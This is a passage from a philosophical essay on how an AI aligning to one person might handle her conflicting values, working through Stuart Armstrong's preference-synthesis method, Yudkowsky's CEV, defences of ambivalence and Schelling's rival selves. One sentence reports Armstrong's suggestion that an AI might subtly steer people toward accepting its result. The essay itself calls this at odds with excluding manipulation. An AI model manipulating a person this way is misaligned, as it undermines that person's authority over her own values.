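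This might help Ana more than it first appears. Suppose she now has three studio days a week and would refuse to give one up for more time with her family. If she had started with two, she might equally refuse to give up a family day to get a third. Whichever she stood to lose would seem to matter more, and this may be part of why she feels torn. An AI could correct for this without favouring music or family. But she would still value both highly, and she might still have no view about how much of one makes up for a given loss of the other.

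Yudkowsky considers a related question about whose judgment should count. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that approval as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather have his current values judge his possible futures, including futures in which he has new desires. This is sensible protection against a future self whose desires come from a drug. However, it leaves Ana's question unanswered, because she would have to judge between a contented future as a composer and a contented future at the centre of her family using her current values, which are in conflict.

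The argument therefore supports consistency in the AI more than in the person it helps. An AI can rank every outcome consistently while Ana still wants both to finish her music and to spend time with her family. Its utility function can value both, with each extra hour of either worth somewhat less than the last, and can also value her deciding for herself.

But it does need someone to set a rate of exchange between wishes, such as how many evenings at home a finished string quartet is worth. This is hardly a problem for Fred, because he would want his hatred to count for nothing. Ana has no settled rate. The AI could infer one from how she has spent her time so far, but that record also reflects deadlines, school holidays and who complained most recently. It could also ask how much weight she thinks each wish should get, as Stuart Armstrong's method does by using people's meta-preferences,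 but she might well answer that neither should ever permanently override the other.

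## How one person's contradictory preferences could be combined: Stuart Armstrong's method

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed published attempt to set such a rate. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), he tries to turn one person's contradictory values into a single reward function, a rule that scores every possible course of events. A resolution is *complete* if it produces a consistent function of this kind. It is *adequate* if it also avoids outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and if any value or meta-preference they hold strongly has a strong influence on the result, unless their other values strongly oppose it. Armstrong thinks earlier attempts aimed for too much elegance. For example, a theory that counts only pleasure is complete, but it ignores most of what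 people care about.

### Weights and endorsements

The AI first lists statements that the person might agree with. In Armstrong's example, someone likes eating bacon and also wants to stay slim. The AI gives each statement v a weight, w(v), from 0 to 100, for how strongly the person accepts it. It also works out an endorsement, θ(v, R), from −1 to 1, for how far the statement counts for or against a reward R. A reward here is a score for one thing. The bacon reward, for instance, is 1 if the person always indulges and 0 if they never do. The total is then:

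total reward = Σ_R max(0, Σ_v w(v) · θ(v, R)) · R

The method calculates how much each reward counts by multiplying every statement's weight by its endorsement of that reward, adding up the results, and replacing a negative sum with zero. It uses zero because disowning a wish is different from wanting its opposite. Someone who wants to be fat positively endorses the opposite of slimness, while someone who just doesn't want to care about their body weight negatively endorses slimness. That negative endorsement can cancel a wish to be thin but can't create a wish to be fat.

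People have not yet formed opinions on many things. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction, and who will oppose it if they first hear it described as lazy people cheating but accept it if they first hear it described as efficient people optimizing. The AI therefore replaces the present weight of a statement with the average weight the person would give it across possible futures, counting later days slightly less. It includes only futures in which the person forms a view and nobody, including the AI, manipulates them. Armstrong admits that he has not defined which futures qualify, and he calls this a critical problem.

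This averaging treats spread differently from CEV. Suppose that in half of Ana's possible futures her music ends up with a weight of 10, and in the other half a weight of 0. Armstrong's AI would give it 5, whereas Yudkowsky would have the AI leave the options open. Armstrong acknowledges that a person like Ana will live in only one of those futures, and that the AI won't be acting on her actual values in either case. If Ana also wanted her values to match the AI's account of them, the AI would have an incentive to push her toward the average.

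Armstrong represents meta-preferences as statements that endorse or oppose other statements. Two statements can oppose each other, so each one's weight would depend on the other's. To avoid this circularity, the AI puts all the statements in some order and leaves the first one's weight unchanged. It then raises or lowers the weight of each later statement depending on how the earlier ones bear on it, but never below zero. The AI repeats this for every possible order and averages the resulting weights.

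Ana's two wishes don't completely reject each other, but suppose they did, and that music had a weight of 60 and family 40. When music comes first, it keeps 60 and family drops to 0. When family comes first, it keeps 40 and music drops to 20. The averages are 40 for music and 20 for family. Both wishes lose weight and the stronger one gains relative to the weaker, but neither disappears.

The same arithmetic also preserves wishes that deserve less protection. If a smoker's craving has a weight of 50 and their wish to be rid of it has a weight of 80, the craving drops to 0 in half of the orders and stays at 50 in the other half, so its average is 25. A single meta-preference, however strong, can at most halve the weight of what it opposes. Fred's hatred of Steve would also keep some of its weight, although his principle against killing would presumably outweigh it.

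### From partial preferences to one function

Armstrong turned the method into a research agenda in 2019 and paid more attention to where the statements come from. They cannot come from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that you cannot infer what people want from what they do without also assuming something about how rational they are. When Ana closes the studio door, she may want solitude and be acting sensibly, or she may want company and be bad at getting it. Armstrong instead draws the statements from how people picture situations and which ones they label as better.

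Armstrong's basic unit is the *partial preference*, which compares two imagined situations that differ in only one respect. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "I don't like getting punched" and preferring one painting to another. The AI finds these preferences by asking the person *one-step hypotheticals* or predicting their answers. These are short questions that a person can answer without a long chain of thought. Armstrong wants them short because a long question can create the preference it was supposed to find. His example of a question that is too complex is whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die. Answering it draws on several preferences at once.

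Ana's partial preferences might include these:

- An unbroken morning in the studio is better than an interrupted one.
- Finishing the string quartet is better than abandoning it.
- Eating dinner with the children is better than hearing about their day afterwards.
- Missing a birthday because of a deadline would be shameful.

The AI also records how strongly she feels about each, which depends partly on where she is when it asks. Armstrong aims to capture a person's preferences at about one moment but allows averaging over a period. A longer period smooths out moods but gives preferences more time to drift or be manipulated. Ana's period would have to include time in both the studio and the kitchen, or the room where the AI asked would affect the result.

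Next, the AI groups Ana's similar preferences and extends them to situations she has not considered. It would probably group her preferences about dinners and birthdays under closeness to her family. Armstrong also separates preferences about the world from preferences about one's own identity. Ana may want good quartets to exist and also want to be someone who writes them. An AI that composed excellent quartets for her would satisfy only the first preference.

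The groups have no common unit, so the AI must put them on one scale before it can combine them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong says he sets the best possible outcome for each preference at 1 and the average outcome at 0, then multiplies by the preference's strength. He had found no method with all the formal properties he wanted. A reader of *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* pointed out that if you have one preference about life in good worlds and another about life in extreme poverty, scaling each separately can make good and bad worlds equally valuable on average. Armstrong then rejected his rule of scaling and adding in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* (2019), because it could give two options the same score even when the only direct comparison between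 them favoured one. He switched to finding the scores that best fit all the comparisons together.

How the AI combines the groups matters even more to Ana. By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world. He thinks this works because preferences are rarely direct opposites, so there is usually a compromise. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. But a preference can be included in the sum and still go unmet. If each hour of music adds 51 points and each hour with the family adds 49, spending every hour on music gives the highest total.

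Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so he combines them with a *smooth minimum*, which depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. Suppose one kind of year scores 9 for music and 2 for family, and another scores 5 for each. A sum favours the first year by 11 to 10. A smooth minimum favours the second by a wide margin, because its lowest score is 5 instead of 2. Ana's wishes are largely about who she is, so this default would protect both of them in how she lives, as well as in the formula.

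However, it would do so because Armstrong chose a rule that favours balance. Ana might instead prefer a few years of intense work followed by a few at home. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences* (2019), Armstrong says that the ideal is to copy how people actually trade off their preferences, without deciding in advance how they do it. That is more respectful of someone who already has a rate of exchange, but the AI would have to build Ana's from her answers to hypothetical questions.

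### What meta-preferences can change

In the 2019 version, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Armstrong arranges them in levels so that they can't refer to one another in a circle, which means he no longer needs to average over every order. A higher level does not win automatically, so a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

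Armstrong's method can still erase a weak preference. In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), he describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. At first, the robot's function gives 10.46 points for each cube in the right bin and 8.60 for each egg, plus some odd scores for objects on the conveyor belt. The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, against preferences unrelated to bins. The two conveyor-belt preferences have weights of 2 and 1, neither of which exceeds the meta-preference's weight, so both disappear. Another meta-preference, for treating the two kinds of object alike, brings their scores closer together without making them equal.

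This version handles the smoker's case better, because a strong enough wish to be rid of the craving could remove it completely. Ana would lose neither of her wishes this way, because she would refuse a pill that took away either one. But her refusal supports both wishes, so it doesn't rank them.

Ana might also say that neither wish should ever permanently override the other. Armstrong's method allows preferences about the procedure the AI uses to combine a person's values, but not about the result. "Give simple preferences extra weight" is allowed, while "the final function should be simple" is not. Ana's demand is about the result, so it would not qualify in that form. But because the function scores whole histories, she could enter the demand as an ordinary preference for a life in which both music and family last. The resulting function would value her music, her family and the survival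 of both, with weights that depend partly on her answers and partly on Armstrong's defaults.

Armstrong's method has further protections against losing a value. The AI gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's concepts may break down. It also includes broad preferences, such as not killing everyone, which should block a disastrous combination of narrower ones. Designers would also check the result against considerations the formula captures badly.

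### Why not simulate long reflection?

An AI could instead simulate Ana thinking about her life for a thousand years and do what she then recommends. Armstrong's distrust of this goes back to his short story *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), in which he wants to be more altruistic and lets an AI turn him into the person he wishes to be. The second Armstrong values all humans equally and cares more about animals. The third sees no good reason to favour humans and extends his concern to all sentient creatures. The fourth finds sentience too vague and includes all living things. The fifth can't draw a clear line around life, so he includes everything worthwhile, such as art. The sixth finds some beauty in everything and values everything. The seventh notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and decides to end all life so that the remaining objects can exist in peace.

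Each version of Armstrong chooses the next, but the first would be horrified by the seventh. Armstrong claims only that reflection could go this way. He wants his initial values to win whenever there is a large conflict, and he gives the seventh version's values no extra weight for having developed from his own. He says torture could also make him accept almost any values, and nobody would think those values should be obeyed.

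Something similar could happen to Ana without any absurd step. She might want to be less irritable when the children interrupt her, then to enjoy the interruptions, then to stop missing the silence. Each change would make her a little kinder by her own standards at the time. By the end she would have lost the wish to compose, even though at the start she would have refused a pill that removed it in one step.

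Yudkowsky replied that he would show the story to the AI as an example of what CEV should not do. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. Others thought the steps were bad reasoning, which a more intelligent Armstrong would notice. Lukas Gloor made a more serious objection, picturing an eighteenth-century man who refuses rights to black people because the same argument would lead to rights for women. The man's horror at the conclusion is no evidence against it. Giving the present self a veto over every later self would prevent a committed racist from ever learning better.

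Given this objection, disliking where reflection ends in the story is not enough to show that it went wrong. But an AI needs some way to tell learning from drift before it can trust the end of a long chain of reflection, and neither Yudkowsky's imagined exchange nor Gloor's reply provides one. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong suggests requiring that the original self, the idealized self and the twice-idealized self all approve of the result. He also argues that stability is a poor test of quality, since someone with no preferences, or very simple ones, is already perfectly consistent. If reflection led many very different minds to the same few conclusions, he would suspect that it had discarded most of what made them different.

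Armstrong's own method allows some reflection. The 2018 version can include thought experiments and the first steps of CEV among the futures it averages. He thinks giving these more weight makes the result more coherent but increases the risk of losing something the person values.

### Objections to the procedure

Charlie Steiner, another researcher interested in how AI could learn human values, likes the general approach but thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compares it with early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand until large models with more computing power did better without them. He also suspects that most of the difficulty is hidden in the first step, finding partial preferences, because the AI must reliably understand how a person is picturing the situation.

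In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong responded to the comparison with image recognition. He argued that researchers could let large models learn to recognise images on their own because they could check whether the labels were correct. There is no correct version of a person's combined preferences to check against, so researchers cannot discover from more data that the procedure has oversimplified them. This answers the first criticism well but does not help with the second, and Armstrong himself says that identifying people's mental models is the more important half of the project.

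Steiner also distrusts meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. A commenter on *A theory of human values* went further, arguing that many people have terrible meta-preferences and that, if there are moral truths to find, the scheme would need some paternalism about how people reason. Armstrong accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that although his method removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, an evil person's function will still be evil.

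Ana might complain instead that the answer could easily have been different. In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) tried a rough version of the method on himself by ranking the Star Wars films. He compared them on criteria such as emotional arcs and iconic characters, then removed the circular preferences. The ranking had not existed in his head beforehand, and he says he would have produced a substantially different one in another mood. He thinks this supports his view that preferences have to be constructed, and he expects an AI to get steadier results by asking more systematically. But a steadier answer need not be more truly Ana's, since an AI could ask the same questions in the same way every time and get the same arbitrary ranking.

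People may also reject the result because an AI produced it. Armstrong expects nearly everyone to do this to some extent, and he has no way to fit the reaction into the formula. He suggests letting the person help build the function, or, if designers were confident that it was safe, that an AI might subtly steer people toward accepting it. The second suggestion is odd because the procedure is designed to exclude manipulation.

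### What the single function leaves out

Armstrong gave his agenda a 10% chance of working as a route to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful to other approaches. He called it version 0.9 because he expected to revise it. He finds four faults in human values, and thought three of them (contradiction, change and openness to manipulation) were fairly easy to deal with. He thought the hardest was that people's concepts do not cover unfamiliar situations, and this became a focus of his later work. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, he discusses how an AI could sensibly extend a concept such as "hot dog" to a new combination of sausage and bread.

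Extending a concept can also settle an inner conflict. Suppose virtual reality let Ana appear convincingly at the dinner table while she stayed in the studio. If that counts as being with her family, she can have much more of both family time and studio time. If it doesn't, the AI has satisfied only a description of her wish. The AI can't determine which is true from the weights alone.

In cases like Ana's, where no meta-preference removes either side, the method preserves both wishes as terms in a utility function but resolves every choice between them. Armstrong wants a utility function because he thinks preferences of other kinds either drift or lead people to lose things they value for no reason. The drawback is that a utility function must either rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes utility functions for neglecting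 the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them.

The difference shows up when one option improves slightly. If a year of music and a year at home had equal scores for Ana, adding one free afternoon to the year of music would make it the better choice. She would probably welcome the afternoon and still not know which year to choose. The AI could treat her weights as uncertain and act cautiously, as Armstrong recommends when it does not know what someone wants. But that still assumes she has a rate of exchange for the AI to discover, or that the AI should give her one.

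## The case for preserving inner conflict

If Ana has no rate at which she would trade music for family, Armstrong's formula has to assign her one. People who would rather preserve her conflict object to that step, but "preserve" can mean several things. An AI could keep both values in force and go on treating her music and her family as important whichever she chooses. It could keep the tension between them, so that she still feels pulled both ways. Or it could leave any ranking of the two to her.

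An AI could do any one of these without the others. Armstrong's method keeps both values in force but ranks every pair of outcomes, so Ana has nothing left to settle. A drug that calmed her without changing what she wants would end the tension but keep both values. An AI that left the matter to her would respect her standing even if she then gave up composing for good. Most philosophical defences of ambivalence support keeping both values in force, but few support keeping the tension for its own sake. The best arguments for her standing come from cases where someone in one mood tries to bind themselves in another mood.

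### Ambivalence as a response to good reasons

Coates (2023), in *In praise of ambivalence*, argues that a will works well when it responds to the reasons the person has. He disagrees with Frankfurt, who thought that ambivalent people defeat themselves. Someone might be torn, much as Ana is, between developing her own talents and meeting her obligations to her family. She has to choose, and she can choose for good reasons. But her reasons for the other course remain, and if she is still sensitive to them, she will still feel drawn to it. To become wholehearted, she would have to stop noticing reasons she still has.

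Coates thinks wholeheartedness is sometimes itself the defect. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to stop the winds that are holding back his fleet. Frankfurt thought the horror was that Agamemnon had to betray himself whatever he chose. Coates thinks the horror is that Agamemnon, once he has decided, embraces the killing wholeheartedly. In his view, a father who did the same thing while torn would have had a better will. Being torn also doesn't prevent people from deciding. Frankfurt's own example of a person who stops checking a sum shows that people can have good reasons to stop deliberating, and they can stop without suppressing the motive they decide against. Coates grants that ambivalent people sometimes delay and end up worse off, but he doesn't count that as a fault in the structure of their wills.

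His argument doesn't imply that extrapolation should preserve every inner conflict. He accepts that a man who has recommitted to his partner should work to lose his remaining feelings for a former mistress, because there is a moral reason against one of the two options. So the defence covers Ana, who is choosing between two good things, but not Fred and his hatred. It also gives less support for preserving the tension itself than one might expect, because if an AI found Ana ten more hours a week, she would feel less torn without ignoring any reasons.

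Ana's wishes compete only because her time is limited, and Frankfurt reserved his diagnosis for desires that are opposed by their nature. Marino (2011), in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, defends people with conflicts of this second kind. She counts two values as inconsistent when no possible world could contain both of the things valued, and she argues that holding both need not be irrational or self-undermining. The version of Ana who loves both needing nobody and being unable to do without her family holds two such values. In practice, she can't have everything she values, so she has to decide what to do this week and will miss something. Anyone who lacks the time to pursue two ambitions fully is in the same position, and if their wills are healthy, it is hard to see why hers should be diseased.

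The difference between the two kinds of conflict still matters for an AI, because it can often end a conflict of circumstances by changing the circumstances. When Ana's values themselves are opposed, the AI can only change her or leave her as she is, so Marino's argument applies in exactly the cases where a designer would be most tempted to change her.

Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence as inconsistent desire that the person has left unresolved. They argue that inconsistent desires can be fitting and, separately, that it can be reasonable to leave them unresolved. If both of Ana's loves are fitting, meaning that their objects deserve them, an AI has grounds to preserve both. Whether she should resolve the conflict also depends on what she would lose by resolving it, and she would lose a love that has nothing wrong with it.

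Logi Gunnarsson goes further in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014). He observes that even Frankfurt's critics, such as Velleman, want enough unity in a person to rule out an extreme conflict he calls radical ambivalence. Gunnarsson argues that being true to yourself sometimes requires this ambivalence. He also considers it a form of alienation from oneself, so he concludes that people must sometimes be alienated from themselves to be true to themselves. Suppose that Ana regards her domestic side as cowardice when she is in the studio, and her composing as vanity when she is at home. Both verdicts come from things she really cares about, so a description of her in which the two sides got along would be false, even if it were more flattering.

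This is close to a defence of the tension itself, but it mostly gives an AI a reason to model Ana accurately, including her contempt. Modelling her accurately doesn't commit the AI to keeping her that way if she later wants to change.

The philosopher Amélie Rorty described "collaborative ambivalence", which arises in the close relationships that form people's identities. In her example, each partner in a couple adopts some of the other's attitudes while keeping their own first response, and so ends up with both. Suppose Ana's husband often says that a childhood happens only once, and she has listened so sympathetically that she now thinks it too. If an AI removed that thought, it would also remove part of how the two of them think together. Rorty valued the skill of remaining ambivalent because it prompts people to keep deliberating with each other. This supports preserving the tension,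 at least while the couple still have something to work out. Collaborative ambivalence also creates a problem for personal CEV, because anyone who extrapolates only Ana's values must decide whether the opinion she got from her husband counts as hers.

### Deciding while divided

These arguments don't settle what Ana should do on Tuesday. Van Gils (2019), in *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, asks how someone can decide without first becoming unified. A practical identity, a term he takes from Christine Korsgaard, is a description under which you value yourself, such as parent or musician. He objects that the ideal of unity doesn't help anyone choose. Juliet is both Romeo's lover and a Capulet, and she would be equally unified whichever identity she put first, so she needs some further principle to choose between them. An AI instructed to make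 Ana coherent would also need a further principle to decide which of her identities to put first.

Van Gils proposes that people explore a conflict instead. They ask whether they have to, or want to, see the division as part of who they are, then look for ways of expressing it that they are comfortable with. His example is a woman raised as a Christian who becomes a revolutionary. Her religion forbids killing, but her politics calls for violence when reform requires it. Van Gils thinks she can express both identities in what she does without ranking them. That's plausible for most of her life, but less so when her comrades ask her to kill. Ana's case is easier because her choices mostly concern hours and weeks, and she can try an arrangement and reverse it. She also does the exploring herself, so the proposal supports her standing as well as both of her values.

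A recent argument about self-control bears on Arbital's unanswered question of which parts of the self should control which others. On the standard view, self-control means resolving a conflict in favour of the option one ranks higher. To extrapolate an Ana with more self-control in this sense, an AI would first need her ranking, which she lacks. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, points out that people also seem to use self-control when they are ambivalent, and even against their better judgment, and defends a conception that doesn't tie self-control to the more valuable option. Ana's week fits this conception well, since she needs self-control both to stay at her desk and to leave it. More self-control would help her carry out either plan but wouldn't help her choose between them.

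### What the unchosen value leaves behind

Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason for thinking that part of a conflict can remain after a good decision. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), he contrasted conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. *Attachments and the Moral Psychology of Internal Conflicts* gives the example of a woman of faith and of science who realizes that her belief in free will is incompatible with her deterministic view of the universe, and who can't bring herself to reject either. If the two really are incompatible, at most one is true, and once she learned which one was false, she would have no reason to keep believing it. But if you want two things and can have only one, getting it doesn't show that the other wasn't worth wanting, and your desire for the other may survive as regret.

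Williams argued that in a moral conflict, as in a conflict of desires, the claim a person doesn't act on can persist. Agamemnon may have acted for the best when he sacrificed his daughter at Aulis, but that doesn't cancel his obligation to her, and he isn't irrational if he lies awake over it. Philosophers call what persists the *remainder*.

Suppose an AI extrapolates Ana, and the idealized Ana chooses her family and feels no regret about the unwritten quartets. She may have learned something, for instance that the quartets would have been bad. Or the procedure may have weakened her response to music, so that she misses something the actual Ana can see. We can't tell which from her calm, for the reason Sidgwick gave about the contented pig. It would be more informative to ask her what she gave up, and whether she would take it back if she could do so without losing anything. If she says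 yes, she still holds both values.

Williams's point also counts against Yudkowsky's measure of muddle. An idealized Ana who would regret either choice looks muddled by that measure, so her wishes would get less weight. If Williams is right, her regret may be an accurate response to a real loss, in which case the procedure would discount her wishes because she recognized that loss.

A value that loses out in a correct decision can still give people something to do. If Ana is right to miss her daughter's birthday for a premiere, she still owes her daughter an apology and perhaps a day out. This counts against the view that regret is only a useful habit, which leads people to break fewer promises and carries over into cases where breaking one was right. An AI that treated the matter as closed because Ana decided correctly would give her poor advice. An AI that scored whole histories, as Armstrong's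 does, could value amends, but only if its designers hadn't already discarded the losing value. This supports keeping both values in force after a decision, though it doesn't require Ana to stay undecided.

### What a single utility function cannot represent

A utility function must rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good, a property that decision theorists call *completeness*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, treats completeness as an assumption that people often fail to meet. On their account, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes they don't put those values on a common scale.

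The paper lists several representations that allow gaps, including a vector, which keeps a separate score for each value. Suppose a year in the studio scores 9 for music and 2 for family, and a year at home scores 3 and 8. One year beats another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, so neither beats the other. Now add a free afternoon with the children to the studio year, raising its scores to 9 and 2.1. The improved studio year beats the original but still doesn't beat the year at home. A single number per option can't reproduce this, because the two original years would have to be tied, and any improvement to one would break the tie.

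Another option is to give each outcome a range of values and rank one outcome above another only when its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. If the studio year is worth between 40 and 70 and the year at home between 45 and 65, the two again go unranked. Ranges are cruder than vectors, because the improved studio year wouldn't rank above the original either, since their ranges overlap. A third option, the conditional preference network or CP-net, stores preferences that hold under a given condition, other things equal. For example, Ana might prefer an evening at home to one in the studio if the children are home. The network leaves two outcomes unranked when their order doesn't follow from the stored preferences.

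The usual objection is that someone with gaps in their ranking is easy to exploit. Suppose Ana has the improved studio year. She swaps it for the year at home, which she doesn't rank below it, and then swaps the year at home for the original studio year, which she doesn't rank below that. She now has something she considers worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors deny that rationality requires a complete ranking and hold that agents can avoid exploitation without one. Ana could, for instance, refuse any option worse than one she has already given up, which would rule out the second swap. Her choices would then depend on what she has given up before as well as on what is on offer, and some decision theorists dislike that.

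The authors also argue that inferring a score from someone's choices and maximizing it suits narrow tasks in which the person is willing to trade values off against each other. Ana will compare a taxi fare with half an hour of composing, but she won't compare her music with her family, so an AI should model when she is willing to make such comparisons. For an AI with broader duties, the authors propose alignment with the ideal of a good assistant, under standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

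That fits a good deal of Ana's life. A good human assistant would book the studio and remind her of the birthday without presuming to rank them. It fits less well with the systems that CEV was meant for, which would make large background decisions that affect Ana without her asking for anything. The paper is also deliberately broad and doesn't claim to offer a decisive argument for any one thesis. Its case for incomplete preferences supports keeping both values and shows that an AI could do so without inventing a fixed trade-off between them. But it doesn't settle who should choose when Ana's preferences don't rank the options, and an AI could make every such choice for her by tossing a coin.

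### Whether an AI can wrong a part by erasing it

If an AI removed Ana's wish to compose, it would wrong Ana. The way people talk about divided minds suggests that it might also wrong someone else, the composer in her. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) explored this way of talking in detail and noticed that people often behave as if two selves took turns in command.

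By rival selves he meant selves that try to frustrate each other, as when a traveller asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film. Changes of mood are different. Someone can spend days absorbed in a laboratory and then a weekend in the mountains, and neither mood discredits the other. By this test Ana mostly has moods, since in the studio she still wants her evenings at home to go well. She would have rival selves if, on a good working day, she signed up for a year abroad because she knew she would refuse by dinner.

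Schelling's main example is a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands the stakes and begs them not to. Nearly everyone sides with the sailors, and Schelling did too at first, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he began to doubt that his thanks would prove them right, since a survivor's gratitude doesn't show that you were right to hurt someone else to save him. Schelling was also judging the pain without feeling it. He tentatively concluded that he could no more weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life than he could add up the pleasures of two different people, and that he had simply taken the side of the Ahab who wanted to live.

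He had the same suspicion about the man who won't get up when the alarm goes off. He observed, "I write only when I am awake," so nobody speaks for the self that would rather stay in bed. An idealized Ana who reflects in long, calm sessions could be partial in the same way.

Schelling's hardest case is a patient who pleads at night for an unbearable life to end and at midday is relieved that nobody took the plea seriously. "Both selves can be authentic," Schelling writes, so the problem is how to deal fairly with two selves that have opposite needs, not which one is the real patient. He also noticed that the way the case is described affects which self people side with. When he presented two equal and opposite wishes, people sided with life. But many such patients can also be described as wanting death and dreading the process of dying, which makes them look more like Ahab.

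If the problem is one of fairness between two selves, then erasing one of them would be grossly unfair. But Schelling claims only that people act *as if* they had rival selves, though he wonders whether they literally do. Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* gives a fuller account, with an example very close to Ana's. Someone values career slightly more than family while at work, and the reverse while at home. Sebo describes a work self and a family self, which share a life and so need a fair compromise. The person reaches one by thinking "I value work and family equally" and acting on that. At home in the morning they might prefer to leave at ten, but they leave at nine, because that is what "I" do. Sebo calls this overall self a centre of psychological gravity, a simplified and partly fictional average that people use to explain and plan their behaviour.

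None of this requires the family self to be a being with its own interests. Sebo's argument depends only on people having somewhat different beliefs and desires in different settings. *The Divided Self* (1990), a Yale dissertation, holds that the self has parts that interact much as persons do. But companies also interact much as persons do, and nobody thinks a merger kills someone. An AI could presumably wrong a part only if that part had a point of view that the rest of the person lacked, and nothing in Ana's case suggests that.

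A weaker complaint remains even if Ana is the only person who could be wronged. Suppose an AI asks her in the studio, in the middle of a good week, whether it should remove her longing for her family, and she agrees. She has consented in one setting to a change she would refuse in another. If Sebo is right that the unified Ana is an average over settings, the AI hasn't consulted the unified Ana. It would wrong Ana by treating one of her moods as the whole of her. This supports her standing to settle the conflict, provided she gets to settle it in both settings.

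### Torment, cruelty and conflicts people want to lose

Praise of ambivalence can sound complacent to someone who is in agony over it. The woman of faith and science becomes anxious, restless and irritable as her conflict goes on, and may come to feel divided from herself. Showing that her distress responds to real reasons doesn't make it bearable. Schelling's remark that anaesthesia has made Ahab's predicament uncommon suggests a better reply. Anaesthesia mostly removed the need to choose, without settling whether Ahab's life was worth the pain or which Ahab was the real one. An AI responsible for a tormented person should look for a similar solution before it changes their values. For Ana, that might be a studio at the end of the garden. If no such solution exists and the suffering is severe, the case for preserving the conflict is weak. The AI could still ease the person's distress without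 treating either value as worthless.

Cruel wishes are harder for defenders of inner conflict to handle. A person who disowns a cruel wish, as Fred does, has no stable conflict, and the arguments above give no reason to preserve the wish. But someone might endorse their cruelty. Schelling imagines a man whose true self comes out only when he is drunk, when he admits that he despises his wife and children and enjoys terrifying them. Schelling would still help keep him sober, and admits he has his own reasons, since other people have a stake in how the man behaves. That seems right, but then the case against the cruel self doesn't rest on what the man would want. Coates's argument avoids protecting the cruel self only because he limits it to conflicts between permissible goods. So anyone who wants extrapolation to preserve conflicts must either judge which values deserve it or let the cruel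 wish keep some weight and rely on everyone else's wishes to outweigh it.

Preserving a conflict can also override the person who has it. Suppose Ana, at sixty, wants to be rid of her longing to compose. She has wanted this for years, at home and in the studio, and understands what she would lose. If an AI refused to resolve the conflict because her ambivalence was a fitting response to two real goods, it would be overriding her, which is what defenders of ambivalence accuse others of doing. The AI can't preserve both the conflict and her authority over her own values, and her authority should take priority. The philosophical arguments show that people can be ambivalent without being irrational or defective, but this doesn't oblige anyone to stay ambivalent.

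It is hard to tell a request like that from one side's attempt to win. Schelling raised a similar problem when he asked whether courts should enforce vows, the promises people make to themselves. As the law stood, a person could always release himself from such a promise, and a health farm couldn't hold a guest who had asked it to ignore any later pleas to leave. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law, since people can bind themselves to others by contract, but he also saw dangers in enforcing vows. The wrong self might act first and lock the other out. Circumstances might change, as when someone who has sworn off tobacco learns that he is dying and may as well smoke. He worried most that other people would extract "voluntary" vows, and cited a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation if she agreed to sterilization. Ana's family or her publisher could put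 subtler pressure on her.

Schelling mentions that legislatures require more than one reading of a bill, and that a society could require people to ratify a dangerous contract three times, at set intervals. An AI could easily adopt a similar safeguard, acting on a request to remove a value only after Ana had repeated it over months, in the studio and at home, without pressure from anyone. The sixty-year-old Ana would meet this requirement. If Ana withdrew her request every weekend and renewed it in every good working week, the AI would leave her as she is. This default favors whichever side of her wants no change by giving it a permanent veto. The two sides might do better by striking a deal, but Schelling thought this would be hard for selves that are never present at the same time and have no mediator.

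## Letting the parts bargain

An AI could be the mediator that Schelling's selves lack. It could model Ana as she is in the studio and as she is at dinner, work out what each would accept, and look for an arrangement that suits both. She would keep both wishes, and the AI would still have a plan to act on. But the plan would depend heavily on which sides of Ana the AI includes and what it assumes will happen if they can't agree.

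### Too many advisers

Bargaining entered the discussion of personal CEV as a reply to a set of older objections. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued against full-information theories of a person's good, such as Railton's. One of his objections, known as "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes over a lifetime, and more information may not reconcile those outlooks. Ana at 25 and Ana at 60, both fully informed, might give opposite advice about the studio. Listening only to Ana at 43 would be arbitrary, and showing that all the Anas agree would take a separate argument. If the AI combines their advice, it needs a rule for weighing one Ana against another.

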